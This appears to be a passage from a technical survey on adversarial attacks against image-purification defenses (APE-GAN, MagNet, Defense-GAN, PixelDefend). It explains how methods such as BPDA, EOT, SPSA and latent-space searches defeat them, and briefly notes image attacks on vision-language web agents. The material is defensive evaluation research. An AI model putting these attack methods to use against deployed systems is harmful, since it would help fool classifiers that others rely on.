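They ran the attack on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, choosing a wrong target label at random for each image. It succeeded every time. The mean Euclidean length of the change was 2.17 on MNIST, compared with 2.04 for the undefended classifier, and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.43. Shen and colleagues had reported a 1.5% error rate on MNIST against an oblivious version of the same attack.

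The 6% increase on MNIST is negligible. The 67% increase on CIFAR-10 is more substantial and would protect a fair number of images at some attack budgets, but it starts from a very low base. A change of length 0.72, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, alters each number by about three of the 255 brightness steps.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the generator increased the adversarial distortion it was meant to remove. On average, the adversarial images were 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 after it. They don't say which dataset these averages come from, and both are larger than the distortions above, so only the comparison is informative. In their pictures, faint lines in the adversarial images become more pronounced after purification. The second two-pixel purifier also enlarges the adversarial change, from length 0.45 to 1.0.

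Some of the 5.8 may be ordinary reconstruction error, which would be there without any attack. The purifier still helped somewhat despite the amplification, since attacks on APE-GAN needed larger perturbations than attacks on the bare classifier. Plausibly, G removed some of the most damaging changes, and the attack made up for most of that loss by finding others that G enlarged.

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) had already shown that generative models can be fooled too. In its experiments, attacks made two autoencoder-type models reconstruct some MNIST digits as a different digit. The classifier was easier to fool than the generative model, which is consistent with purification making attacks somewhat harder.

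The same approach worked on ImageNet against the High-level representation Guided Denoiser, a non-GAN network trained to clean images before classification. Its developers had acknowledged that their white-box attacks were actually oblivious attacks. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran standard PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. At a budget of 4/255, smaller than those in the original denoiser paper, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the classifier output any chosen label.

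### MagNet and the attempt to keep the weights secret

The attacks on APE-GAN used its weights. Meng and Chen (2017) had already acknowledged in *MagNet* that their own purifier would fail against an attacker who had its weights. They wrote that such an attacker could treat the purifier and the classifier as one "composite classifier", and when they tried this themselves, accuracy fell to about zero. They therefore claimed security only in the gray-box setting, where the attacker does not know the purifier's weights.

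MagNet combines detectors, which reject images too far from normal ones, with an autoencoder that reconstructs the rest. Meng and Chen compared the autoencoder's weights to a cryptographic key. A cipher is secure because an attacker can't feasibly try every key, so they proposed training many autoencoders and picking one at random for each session or even each image. During training, they penalized similarity between the autoencoders' outputs.

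They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders and no detectors. An attack built against one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about zero when the defender used that same autoencoder, but left it above 90% when the defender used any of the others. When the defender chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was 80% to 82%. This is almost exactly the accuracy expected if attacks don't transfer, since the defender draws the attacked autoencoder one time in eight and seven-eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The defense therefore depended on attacks hardly transferring between autoencoders. Transfer was unlikely in this test because each attack targeted a single autoencoder and stopped as soon as the image crossed the decision boundary.

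Carlini and Wagner instead trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use, and looked for a change that fooled all of them. They minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓ_c(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0).

Rⱼ is the j-th copy of the rewriting autoencoder, and ℓ_c is the same kind of loss as in the APE-GAN attack, with a small margin to push the image slightly past the boundary. Dⱼ measures how abnormal the image looks to the j-th detector, and τⱼ is the level at which that detector rejects it. The attackers made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed the copies would probably pass the originals too.

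They then tested the images on a MagNet whose weights they had never used. On MNIST, 99% succeeded, with a mean distortion length of 2.25 compared with 1.64 for the undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10, all succeeded, with a mean of 0.45 compared with 0.30. They had not tuned the number of copies or the safety margin, so these distortions are probably larger than necessary.

The comparison with a cryptographic key fails because autoencoders trained for the same task resemble one another. Decrypting with the wrong key normally produces gibberish, but attacking the wrong autoencoder produces gradients that are mostly right for the real one, and averaging over 32 autoencoders filters out much of what is peculiar to each. The attacker needs the training recipe, which keeping the weights secret doesn't hide. However, Carlini and Wagner knew the classifier's weights, as MagNet's threat model allows,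 so they had to imitate only the purifier.

In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) got past MagNet with an oblivious attack, meaning one designed without knowledge of the defense. They attacked the bare classifier with a method that also penalizes the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels. About 90% of the resulting images got past MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the standard Carlini-Wagner attack. They trained their own MagNet and couldn't reproduce the original's strong results, so the defense they beat may have been weaker. Even so, MagNet's success against oblivious attacks seems to have depended heavily on which attack was used to test it.

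### Whether real attackers have this much access

One objection is that few real attackers have the weights of the system they want to fool. A company that runs a classifier behind a web service publishes neither the classifier nor the purifier. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which proposes an attack that needs no weights, notes that gradients and even confidence scores are unavailable in most real settings.

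An attacker can also plausibly know the main model but not the purifier. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider software agents that read web pages using an openly available vision-language model. Anyone who supplies a picture for a page can download that model and attack it without knowing how a particular operator cleans its inputs. They call this attacker "grey-box", but Meng and Chen's gray-box attacker knows everything about the purifier except the weights, a difference that matters a great deal when comparing results.

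Secrecy helps somewhat in such a case. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which JPEG compression cut the success rate of attacks on one such model from 93.3% to 21.6%. Optimizing the attack through the compression step raised the rate to 53.3%. An attacker who didn't consider JPEG would have missed that gain of about 32 percentage points, but JPEG is one of the first things an attacker would try.

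The standard reply comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in the 19th century that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to machine learning. A defense may keep some limited information secret, such as random numbers drawn fresh for each input, but its designers should explain why an attacker couldn't extract it. They can't reasonably assume that the algorithm itself will stay hidden. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) is less strict about secrecy in practice. It accepts secrecy as one measure among many but warns against making it the main protection.

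Some defenders have tried to meet this standard. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, publish their algorithm, keep only a key secret, and claim security only against attackers who lack the key. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes testing every defense against both an attacker with the weights and a "translucent-box" attacker who knows only the training process. It treats robustness to the first as the ultimate goal and robustness to the second as useful progress in the meantime.

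These positions are reasonable, but they don't justify the oblivious test, because an attacker without the weights can still know that a purifier exists, guess its type and train a copy. Athalye and colleagues hold that a convincing threat model must at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Athalye and Carlini write that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". Carlini and Wagner had introduced the oblivious attacker only as an extremely weak case, to show that some defenses failed even against it.

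The stronger argument against relying on secrecy is that it protects undefended classifiers too. Carlini and Wagner took a defense that trains a network to detect adversarial digits and made two copies, each trained on half of the MNIST training data. They attacked one copy and submitted the resulting images to the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean perturbation length of 5.3. Against an undefended network, the same procedure had the same success rate, with a mean length of 5.1. With direct access to the undefended network, attacks needed a length of only 2.05. Hiding the weights therefore more than doubled the perturbation needed, and the defense added another 4%. Researchers who test a purifier only against attackers without its weights can easily credit it with protection that comes from hiding the weights.

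*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that hiding which bytes the model reads made transferred attacks on a deployed file-scanning system much less successful, but that attackers regained a success rate of nearly 100% by altering more of the file.

The attacker's copy of the purifier may not have to be the same type as the real one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, built attacks through a single diffusion purifier, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a trained model. They tested these attacks on pipelines with other purifiers, based on filtering, compression or diffusion. At a budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. They warn that switching at random among purifiers, as MagNet does, may fail for this reason. However, they did not test GAN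 purifiers, and every pipeline used the same classifier, which the attacker had. Attacks built through weak purifiers also worked poorly against strong diffusion purifiers.

An attacker who can query the deployed system may not need a copy of it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduces the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the system already misclassifies and moves it step by step toward the original image, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. The attack uses no gradients or scores. The labels come from the purifier and the classifier together, so the search is an end-to-end attack from its first query, even if the attacker doesn't know about the purifier.

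## Attacking a purifier that gives no usable gradient

The attacks on APE-GAN and MagNet worked by backpropagating through the purifier, which is easy when the purifier is a single network. Defense-GAN instead runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starts for every image. An attacker can avoid backpropagating through this loop, although Samangouei and colleagues argued that an attack would have to "un-roll" it and carry the gradient back through all 200 steps, which they rightly considered difficult.

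### Differentiating through the search

With a single start and no momentum, J_t, the derivative of the latent code with respect to the image, follows the recursion given earlier: J_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t)J_t + 2ηG′(z_t)ᵀ, where η is the step size. The starting code doesn't depend on the image, so J_0 = 0. Substituting each step into the next gives, after L steps,

J_L = Σ (I − ηH_{L−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) · 2ηG′(z_t)ᵀ, summed over t = 0, …, L − 1.

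The factor 2ηG′(z_t)ᵀ is the image's direct influence on the search at step t. The matrices in front of it carry that influence through all the later steps.

Each matrix contains the second derivatives of the reconstruction error,

H = 2G′ᵀG′ + 2 Σᵢ (Gᵢ(z) − xᵢ)∇²Gᵢ(z),

where i runs over the pixels. In a direction where H has curvature h, the matrix I − ηH multiplies whatever passes through it by 1 − ηh. If h lies between 0 and 2/η, the influence fades. If h is negative, as it can be on a surface with many hills and valleys, or if h is above 2/η, so that the steps overshoot, the influence grows. Either way the effect compounds over 200 steps.

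The same product appears when researchers differentiate through the training of a neural network. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) traces exploding gradients to it. Calculating the gradient exactly does not always help. In *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues differentiated through runs in which a learned optimizer trained small networks on MNIST. Over a few training steps, the loss varied smoothly with the optimizer's settings. Over more steps, it became jagged in places, and at some settings the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. The gradient on such a surface is the correct slope at one point, but it is a poor guide to which direction is downhill a short distance away.

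Fading early influences don't by themselves make J_L vanish, because the last term of the sum has no matrices in front of it. If the search converges to a stable minimum, the sum approaches 2H⁻¹G′ᵀ, which is a usable derivative, though it may get there slowly. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, show that the derivative can move away from its limit for many steps while the search itself steadily improves. Their bound on the derivative's error includes the factor kρᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of steps and ρ is the fraction of the search's own error that remains after each step. For ρ = 0.99, the search's error after 200 steps is at most 13% of its starting value, but the factor kρᵏ⁻¹ is still 27, down from a peak of about 37 after 100 steps. A search that stops early, as Defense-GAN's does, can therefore return a good image while its derivative is far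 from that of a true projection. The analysis assumes that every start leads to the same solution, which isn't the case for Defense-GAN, so if anything the real search is likely to behave worse.

Memory is the other difficulty. Backpropagation needs the intermediate values from every step, so storage grows in proportion to the number of steps, L. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the standard remedy, checkpointing, which stores only some of the states and recomputes the rest, so that storage grows with the square root of L. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, move the output of each step off the graphics card and rebuild one step at a time during the backward pass, so the card's memory use doesn't grow with L.

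This would take little memory for Defense-GAN, because the state to store after each step is barely larger than the latent code. With 100 numbers per code, 200 steps require 20,000 numbers for each start, about as many as 26 MNIST images contain. In their 2026 list of purifiers, Wang and colleagues mark Defense-GAN simply as differentiable, but warn that most of the diffusion purifiers may run out of memory.

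### Why a difficult gradient is not robustness

The difficulty of computing a gradient has no effect on which images within the budget the pipeline mislabels. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that anyone can make a classifier non-differentiable by having it return a hard choice of label instead of probabilities, and that this removes no adversarial examples. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as

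L(θ) − L̂(θ, attack),

where L is the average over test images of the worst loss possible within the budget and L̂ is the average loss that the attack manages to cause. An experiment measures only L̂, so an obscure model and a robust one can get the same score.

Making attacks take more computation doesn't secure a purifier the way it secures a cipher. The best known attack on a good cipher takes an astronomical amount of computation, whereas attacks on these purifiers take a modest amount, which falls whenever somebody finds a shortcut. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

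Du and colleagues give a recent example, a diffusion purifier tested on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The purifier's original paper reported 70.6% accuracy against an attack that used approximate gradients. When Du and colleagues tested it, accuracy was 61.6% against a later attack and 42.8% against their own attack, which used exact gradients. Clean accuracy was 93.3% in both of their tests, so the difference came from the attack.

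### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the way a defense is built, as opposed to masking that a network acquires during training. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defense includes an operation with no useful derivative. JPEG compression rounds numbers, for example, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero.
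- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defense makes random choices. A gradient computed for one draw can be a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation in which each step feeds the next.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defenses it examined. Its attacks completely defeated six of those seven and partly defeated the other, Defense-GAN.

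"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" classes Defense-GAN under vanishing or exploding gradients, but the defense also has features of the paper's other two categories, stochastic and shattered gradients. Its starting codes are random, and its output can jump between the results of different starting codes. The randomness doesn't seem to explain the strong results in the original Defense-GAN paper. Samangouei and colleagues gave their attacker the starting codes, and accuracy was about the same when they withheld them.

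### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around a bad gradient by replacing it with the gradient of a similar, simpler function. In the pipeline's gradient, J_g(x)ᵀ∇ᵤL, only the purifier's Jacobian, J_g, causes trouble. BPDA uses the Jacobian of a differentiable stand-in, ĝ, instead. One step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the real purifier on the current image to get u = g(x).
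2. Give u to the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier to get ∇ᵤL.
4. Multiply by J_ĝ(x)ᵀ, as if ĝ had produced u.
5. Move x in the resulting direction, bring it back within the budget if necessary, and return to the first step.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, ĝ(x) = x. A purifier is supposed to return an image much like the one it receives, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of the identity is 1. The multiplication then changes nothing, and the attacker applies the classifier's gradient at the purified image directly to the unpurified one:

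∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

The attack does not need to unroll the purification. For Defense-GAN, each attack step requires one ordinary purification plus one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. The steps are inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more of them.

The attack must run the real purifier on the forward pass. If the identity function replaces the purifier on both the forward and backward passes, the attack becomes the oblivious attack on the classifier alone. Athalye and colleagues report that this substitution was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a purifier that BPDA defeated.

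In the two-pixel example, the classifier's score is 4a + 3b, and the purifier keeps a and sets b to 0. The exact gradient of the pipeline is (4, 0), but identity BPDA uses (4, 3), so the attack lowers both pixels although the pipeline responds only to a. Each unit of length lowers a by 0.8, and the score reaches zero after a change of length 1.25, at the image (0, −0.75). Following the exact gradient takes a change of length only 1.0. With a budget between 1.0 and 1.25, BPDA would therefore fail and make the image look safe when it isn't.

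For any linear score w·x and any purifier P that projects perpendicularly onto a flat surface through the clean image, identity BPDA overstates the change needed by a factor of ‖w‖/‖Pw‖. The purifier increases the change an attack needs by the same factor, so the three lengths in the example, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.25, increase by a quarter at each step. Identity BPDA's direction never moves the purified image's score the wrong way, because w·Pw = ‖Pw‖², which can't be negative. But it can be very inefficient, with a factor of about 2.8 if the surface has 100 dimensions out of MNIST's 784 and w points in a random direction.

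The identity stand-in can fail completely against other purifiers. The second purifier in the example turned (a, b) into (a − 2b, 0), and an exact attack beat it with a change of length 0.45. Identity BPDA again moves along −(4, 3), but this time the pipeline's score, 4a − 8b, rises by 1.6 per unit of length, so the attack fails at every budget even though the purifier is worse than having no purifier. Something similar may happen with real purifiers that alter images heavily, since Wang and colleagues describe identity BPDA as ineffective against diffusion-based ones. *PurSAMERE* (2026) still relies on it, with 20 and 200 steps, to test a purifier that also solves an optimization problem for every image.

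**A trained stand-in** can approximate the purifier more closely. The attacker runs the purifier on many images, trains an ordinary network to reproduce its outputs, and uses that network's Jacobian in the fourth step. The attack can work even if the stand-in is imperfect. For example, if a stand-in for the first two-pixel purifier shrank b to a fifth of its value instead of to zero, its gradient would be (4, 0.6), and the attack would succeed at length 1.01.

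In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked purifiers that compress and decompress ImageNet photographs, using a trained U-Net, a common type of image-to-image network, as a stand-in for the purifier. This attack and PGD with the purifier's own gradients were the most effective of those they tried. Some purifiers partly resisted. One that filled in realistic detail kept 21.2% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, although the attacks ran for only ten steps by default. A failed attack with a trained stand-in is weak evidence that a purifier is robust, because two functions can have nearly equal outputs and quite different derivatives.

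For Defense-GAN there is also a stand-in that needs no training. Suppose the search has converged and its output matches the input. The second part of H is then zero, and the Jacobian of the whole purifier becomes

G′(G′ᵀG′)⁻¹G′ᵀ.

This is the perpendicular projection onto the generator's range near that image, as in the two-pixel example. An attacker can apply it by differentiating the generator at the final code and, for a code of 100 numbers, solving a system of 100 equations. This is a case of implicit differentiation, which Mehmood and colleagues describe as the standard alternative to unrolling. Using the projection instead of the identity would avoid wasting effort on directions the purifier discards, but only approximately, because Defense-GAN's search stops before it converges. Athalye and colleagues don't report trying it.

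### Expectation over Transformation

BPDA doesn't deal with randomness. If each purification starts from new random codes, an image that fools the pipeline on one run may fail on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) has the attacker optimize the average over runs. Write t for one random version of the purifier, drawn from the distribution T of possible versions. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients,

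∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x)),

where t₁, …, t_k are k fresh draws.

EOT defeated a defense that randomly resized each ImageNet picture and padded it with zeros. The defense's designers had tested attacks on a small set of fixed resizings, and the strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. They had called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by sampling from the random choices, and reduced accuracy to 0%. For another randomized defense, ten samples per step were enough to give useful gradients.

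Against a purifier that is both random and hard to differentiate, an attacker can combine BPDA and EOT by averaging BPDA gradients over several purifications. The running times that Samangouei and colleagues report for Defense-GAN allow a rough estimate of how long this takes. One purification with 200 steps and ten starts took about 0.68 seconds, so a BPDA attack of 1,000 steps would need about 11 minutes of purification per image, or nearly two hours with ten draws per step. The slow search hinders researchers testing the defense more than attackers, because an attacker may need only one image, while testing all 10,000 MNIST test images one at a time would take 78 days on the same GPU, even without EOT.

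### PixelDefend falls from 46% to 9%

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a purifier similar to Defense-GAN that uses a PixelCNN instead of a GAN. A PixelCNN estimates the probability of each pixel value given the pixels before it. The purifier goes through the image row by row and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance, which is 16 of the 255 brightness steps on CIFAR-10. They reported that an ordinarily trained classifier had 46% accuracy with the purifier under their strongest attack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 0% without it.

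PixelDefend describes an end-to-end attack that unrolled a differentiable version of the purifier and ran an iterated form of FGSM through it. The gradients vanished, and the resulting images were identical to the originals. Producing 100 of them took about ten hours. The paper gives two further reasons to think that such attacks would be hard. Gradient descent had worked badly on the purifier's own optimization problem, and the PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately, so a change that fooled one was less likely to fool the other. Only the separate training concerns whether adversarial examples exist, and the paper offers no measurement to support that argument. It promises a code release and invites attacks.

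Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce a classifier's accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9% at the same budget. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it made the classifier no more robust.

Uesato and colleagues reached nearly the same figure with SPSA, an attack that uses no derivatives. It shifts every pixel value up or down at random by a small amount δ, measures the loss, then measures it again with all the shifts reversed. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2δ, estimates the slope in that random direction, and an average over many random directions gives a usable step. The attack needs only the outputs of the purifier and classifier, so a longer computation inside the purifier makes the estimate slower but no less accurate. SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 10%. This isn't an exact replication, because they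 used a variant of the purifier that optimizes by gradient descent. Still, two attacks with such different weaknesses are unlikely to produce similar results by accident, so most of the original 46% was very likely due to failed attacks.

### Defense-GAN falls only to 55%

Samangouei and colleagues ran their own white-box test by unrolling the search and applying the Carlini-Wagner attack. Athalye and colleagues report that the attack caused misclassification only 30% of the time on the most vulnerable model and less than 5% on the strongest. Because the attack can change an input by any amount, it should always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling the search "breaks gradients". If they are right, the low rates reflect the attack's failure rather than the defense's strength.

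The broken gradient is probably the main cause of the result. The attack's weak settings don't explain it on their own, because the same settings were enough to fool the undefended MNIST classifiers on most images.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked Defense-GAN with BPDA, adding a penalty on the Euclidean length of the change to the image. Accuracy on MNIST fell to 55%, and no successful attack required a normalized distortion above 0.0051. This limit corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 4.0, or 2.8 times the average change that fools the undefended classifier.

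The paper reports inconsistent success rates for this attack. The main text gives 45%, which matches the 55% accuracy in the summary table. The appendix first reports "50% success" and a few paragraphs later gives 55% accuracy again. The 50% may be a loose rounding, but the paper doesn't explain it. The 55% accuracy figure is safer to cite.

The drop in accuracy from nearly 99% to 55% is enough to refute the claim that the search keeps gradient-based attackers out. It doesn't establish how robust Defense-GAN is, because another attack might succeed on the images that survived this one. If 55% were its true robustness, that would be impressive, since APE-GAN had failed on every MNIST image tested, at an average perturbation length of 2.17.

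There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. The paper doesn't specify which stand-in it used for Defense-GAN. If it was the identity, the attack may have wasted much of its budget on changes that the search discards, as in the two-pixel example. The description of the attack also doesn't include averaging over the random starts. But nobody had shown that a better attack would succeed within the same distance, and Defense-GAN kept its reputation for a while. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) still called it the best-performing purifier against white-box attacks in practice, and tested it with the same method, setting the gradient of the projection step to 1.

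Athalye and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to an inexact search. A perfect projection would not change an image already in the generator's range, but Defense-GAN's search often returns a different image. On this reading, part of the defense's strength comes from projection errors, and a better search could make it easier to attack.

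## Adversarial examples that the generator itself can produce

A perfect projection does not change an image that is already in the generator's range. Defense-GAN's second premise, that adversarial changes lie outside the range, can therefore hold only if the generator cannot produce an image that is close to a real one and that the classifier mislabels. An attacker can test this by searching the range for such an image.

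### Searching over latent codes

Athalye and colleagues did this search by changing variables. Suppose a purifier g is hard to differentiate, but a differentiable function h produces only images that g does not change, so g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The pipeline's output for such an image is f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the attacker can optimize z without differentiating g. If Defense-GAN projected perfectly, its own generator would serve as h, because the closest image in the range to G(z) is G(z). This method uses the exact gradient, which BPDA approximates, but it searches only the generator's range instead of all pixels.

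The attack looks for a code z that minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. It starts from the code whose image is closest to the real image x. Each step differentiates through the generator once, so the 200-step search that Samangouei and colleagues relied on for protection plays no part in the gradient. A run of 50,000 steps took less than a minute per image.

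The search for adversarial examples that the generator can produce succeeded every time. The mean distortion on MNIST was 0.0027 in per-pixel units, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. In Euclidean length, that is about 2.12 compared with 1.45, or 46% larger. The premise that the generator cannot produce adversarial examples is therefore false on MNIST, the dataset where Defense-GAN had its best results. Perfect projection would still have some value, because the attacker would have to make a larger change.

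In the earlier two-pixel example, the purifier's range is the line of images (z, 0). A search along this line finds that the smallest change that fools the classifier has length 1.0.

That example assumes the clean image x lies in the generator's range. Real images usually lie slightly outside it, so the latent search changes x more than necessary. If the range is flat, x is a distance r from it, and the attack has to move a distance s along it, then the in-range adversarial image is √(r² + s²) from x. The attacker could instead add to x only the difference between the final and starting generated images. This changes x by s, and a perfect projection maps the result to the same adversarial image. The figure of 2.12 includes the generator's reconstruction error, so it probably overstates the change an attacker would need against a perfect projection. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient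 Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a similar construction for attacks in general. It adds the difference between two generated images to the original, which expands the search from k dimensions to up to 2k because each generated image has its own k-number code.

### Why ordinary attacks seemed to support the premise

The images that standard attacks produce tend to leave the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* on a synthetic dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts. They rotated, stretched and shifted the letters by known amounts, so they knew exactly which images belonged to the manifold and could project onto it. When they attacked a classifier with PGD and projected the resulting images onto the manifold, they almost always recovered the original image. Each adversarial image's distance to the manifold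 nearly equaled the size of the adversarial change, so the changes were almost perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same pattern on handwritten characters, where they roughly approximated the manifold locally from each image's 50 nearest neighbors.

They then searched over latent codes and found adversarial examples on the manifold too, though with much more difficulty. The changes looked different from ordinary adversarial noise. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar from a picture of a pullover. These changes were also usually larger in pixel terms, which explains why an attack looking for the smallest change rarely finds them. Projecting the output of standard attacks removes the noise, but this is little evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who searches the generator's range.

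The factor of 1.46 on MNIST suggests that the undefended classifier's weak directions were far from perpendicular to Defense-GAN's range. By the earlier formula for linear scores, about 68% of the weight vector's length remains after projection, compared with 36% for a random vector and a 100-dimensional range. Real classifiers are not linear, so this is only a rough guide. But the generator has to reproduce the features that distinguish one digit from another, which are the features the classifier uses.

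Adversarial perturbations within the generator's range are still generally harder to find than unrestricted ones. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) found that, on generated images, classifiers were much more robust to changes that stay in the image distribution than to unrestricted changes.

The weakness also appears with generators that produce realistic photographs. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues trained one such generator, StyleGAN, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. They replaced each photograph with its closest match in the generator's range, then attacked classifiers by altering the latent codes. A normally trained classifier fell from 74.72% accuracy to 0.26%. A classifier adversarially trained on pixel changes kept 38.88% accuracy against PGD in pixel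 space but only 7.23% against the latent attack. The attack capped how much the latent code could change, but not how much the pixels could, so the results don't measure how small the visible changes could be. They do show that a GAN's range can contain many images that fool a classifier.

### What a perfect projection could guarantee

Suppose the clean image lies in the generator's range, and let r_in be its distance to the nearest in-range image that the classifier labels differently. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that a perfect projection followed by the classifier resists every change shorter than r_in/2. If the attacker makes a change of length d, the closest in-range image to the altered image is at most d away, because the clean image is in range and is itself d away. The projected image is then at most 2d from the clean one,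 so its label is still correct if 2d is less than r_in.

The robustness of this pipeline also can't exceed r_in, since the attacker can submit the in-range adversarial image. With a perfect projection, the pipeline's robustness is therefore between half of r_in and r_in. If 2.12 were the true average of r_in for MNIST, the theorem would guarantee an average of only 1.06, less than the undefended classifier's 1.45. Projection may do better than this guarantee, as it does in the flat two-pixel example, but the theorem alone doesn't show that it helps.

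Fawzi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on r_in. Suppose the generator never stretches distances between codes by more than a factor L, no class contains more than half the images, and images are scaled to be as long, on average, as their codes. Then more than 80% of generated images are within a distance of 2L of a differently labeled image that the generator can also produce. A typical image has a length of about 10 when the code has 100 entries, so with L = 1, a change of about a fifth of the image's length is enough. This holds for every classifier, including a human viewer, so some of these changes must alter what the picture shows, and the theorem doesn't separate those changes from adversarial examples.

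A continuous generator that draws its codes from a single Gaussian has a range in one connected piece, even when the classes in the data form separate pieces, as images of 3s and images of 8s presumably do. In that case the range must contain intermediate images that belong to neither class. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) prove in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* that the generator produces some such images with more than negligible probability. Any path through the range from a 3 to an 8 crosses these intermediate images, and the classifier's label has to change somewhere along the path. If it changes while the picture is still clearly a 3, the range contains an adversarial example.

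### Why those images failed against the real defense

The attack failed when Athalye and colleagues gave their in-range adversarial images to the actual Defense-GAN. An exact search would have returned these images unchanged, but the defense's search is inexact and altered them.

Jang and colleagues observed large errors of this kind in two-dimensional toy datasets. They moved points 0.2 away from the data, perpendicular to it, then used a projection defense to try to recover the originals. The average distance between the recovered and original points was 0.65, 0.70 and 1.52 on the three datasets, whereas an ideal projection would have had no error. Some searches began near the wrong class and stayed there, while others ended at points between the classes. The generative models were invertible and could in principle produce every point in the plane, so the experiment measures a search's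 tendency to settle in the wrong or unlikely places, not distance from a thin range.

The latent search was also likely to produce images that were only just adversarial, because its penalty on distance from the original favored stopping soon after the classifier's label changed. In the two-pixel example, an attack might stop at (−0.01, 0), which the classifier mislabels. If the purifier's search returns a value of a that is off by 0.05 in either direction, the label will be right about half the time. Moving the image to (−0.1, 0) increases the distance penalty only slightly and makes the label wrong every time.

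Projection errors can also harm the defender by turning a correctly classified image into a misclassified one. An attacker who accounts for these errors can choose images that stay misclassified despite them. The first latent attack didn't try to do this.

### The overpowered attack

*The Robust Manifold Defense*, by Jalal, Ilyas, Daskalakis and Dimakis, introduces Invert-and-Classify, a defense very similar to Defense-GAN that also finds the closest generated image and classifies that. The paper approaches the problem more generally by examining how far apart the purified versions of a clean image and an attacked image can be.

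Let x be the clean image and x′ the attacked one, with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. Call their purified versions G(z) and G(z′), and assume that each purified image is within η of the image it came from. By the triangle inequality,

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε.

Every successful attack under these conditions therefore produces a pair of generated images at most 2η + ε apart with different labels. The "overpowered attack" searches for such pairs by solving

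max over z, z′ of ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖², with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε,

where C gives the classifier's output probabilities. The attacker chooses both images, including the one that plays the part of the clean image, and can place them further apart than ε.

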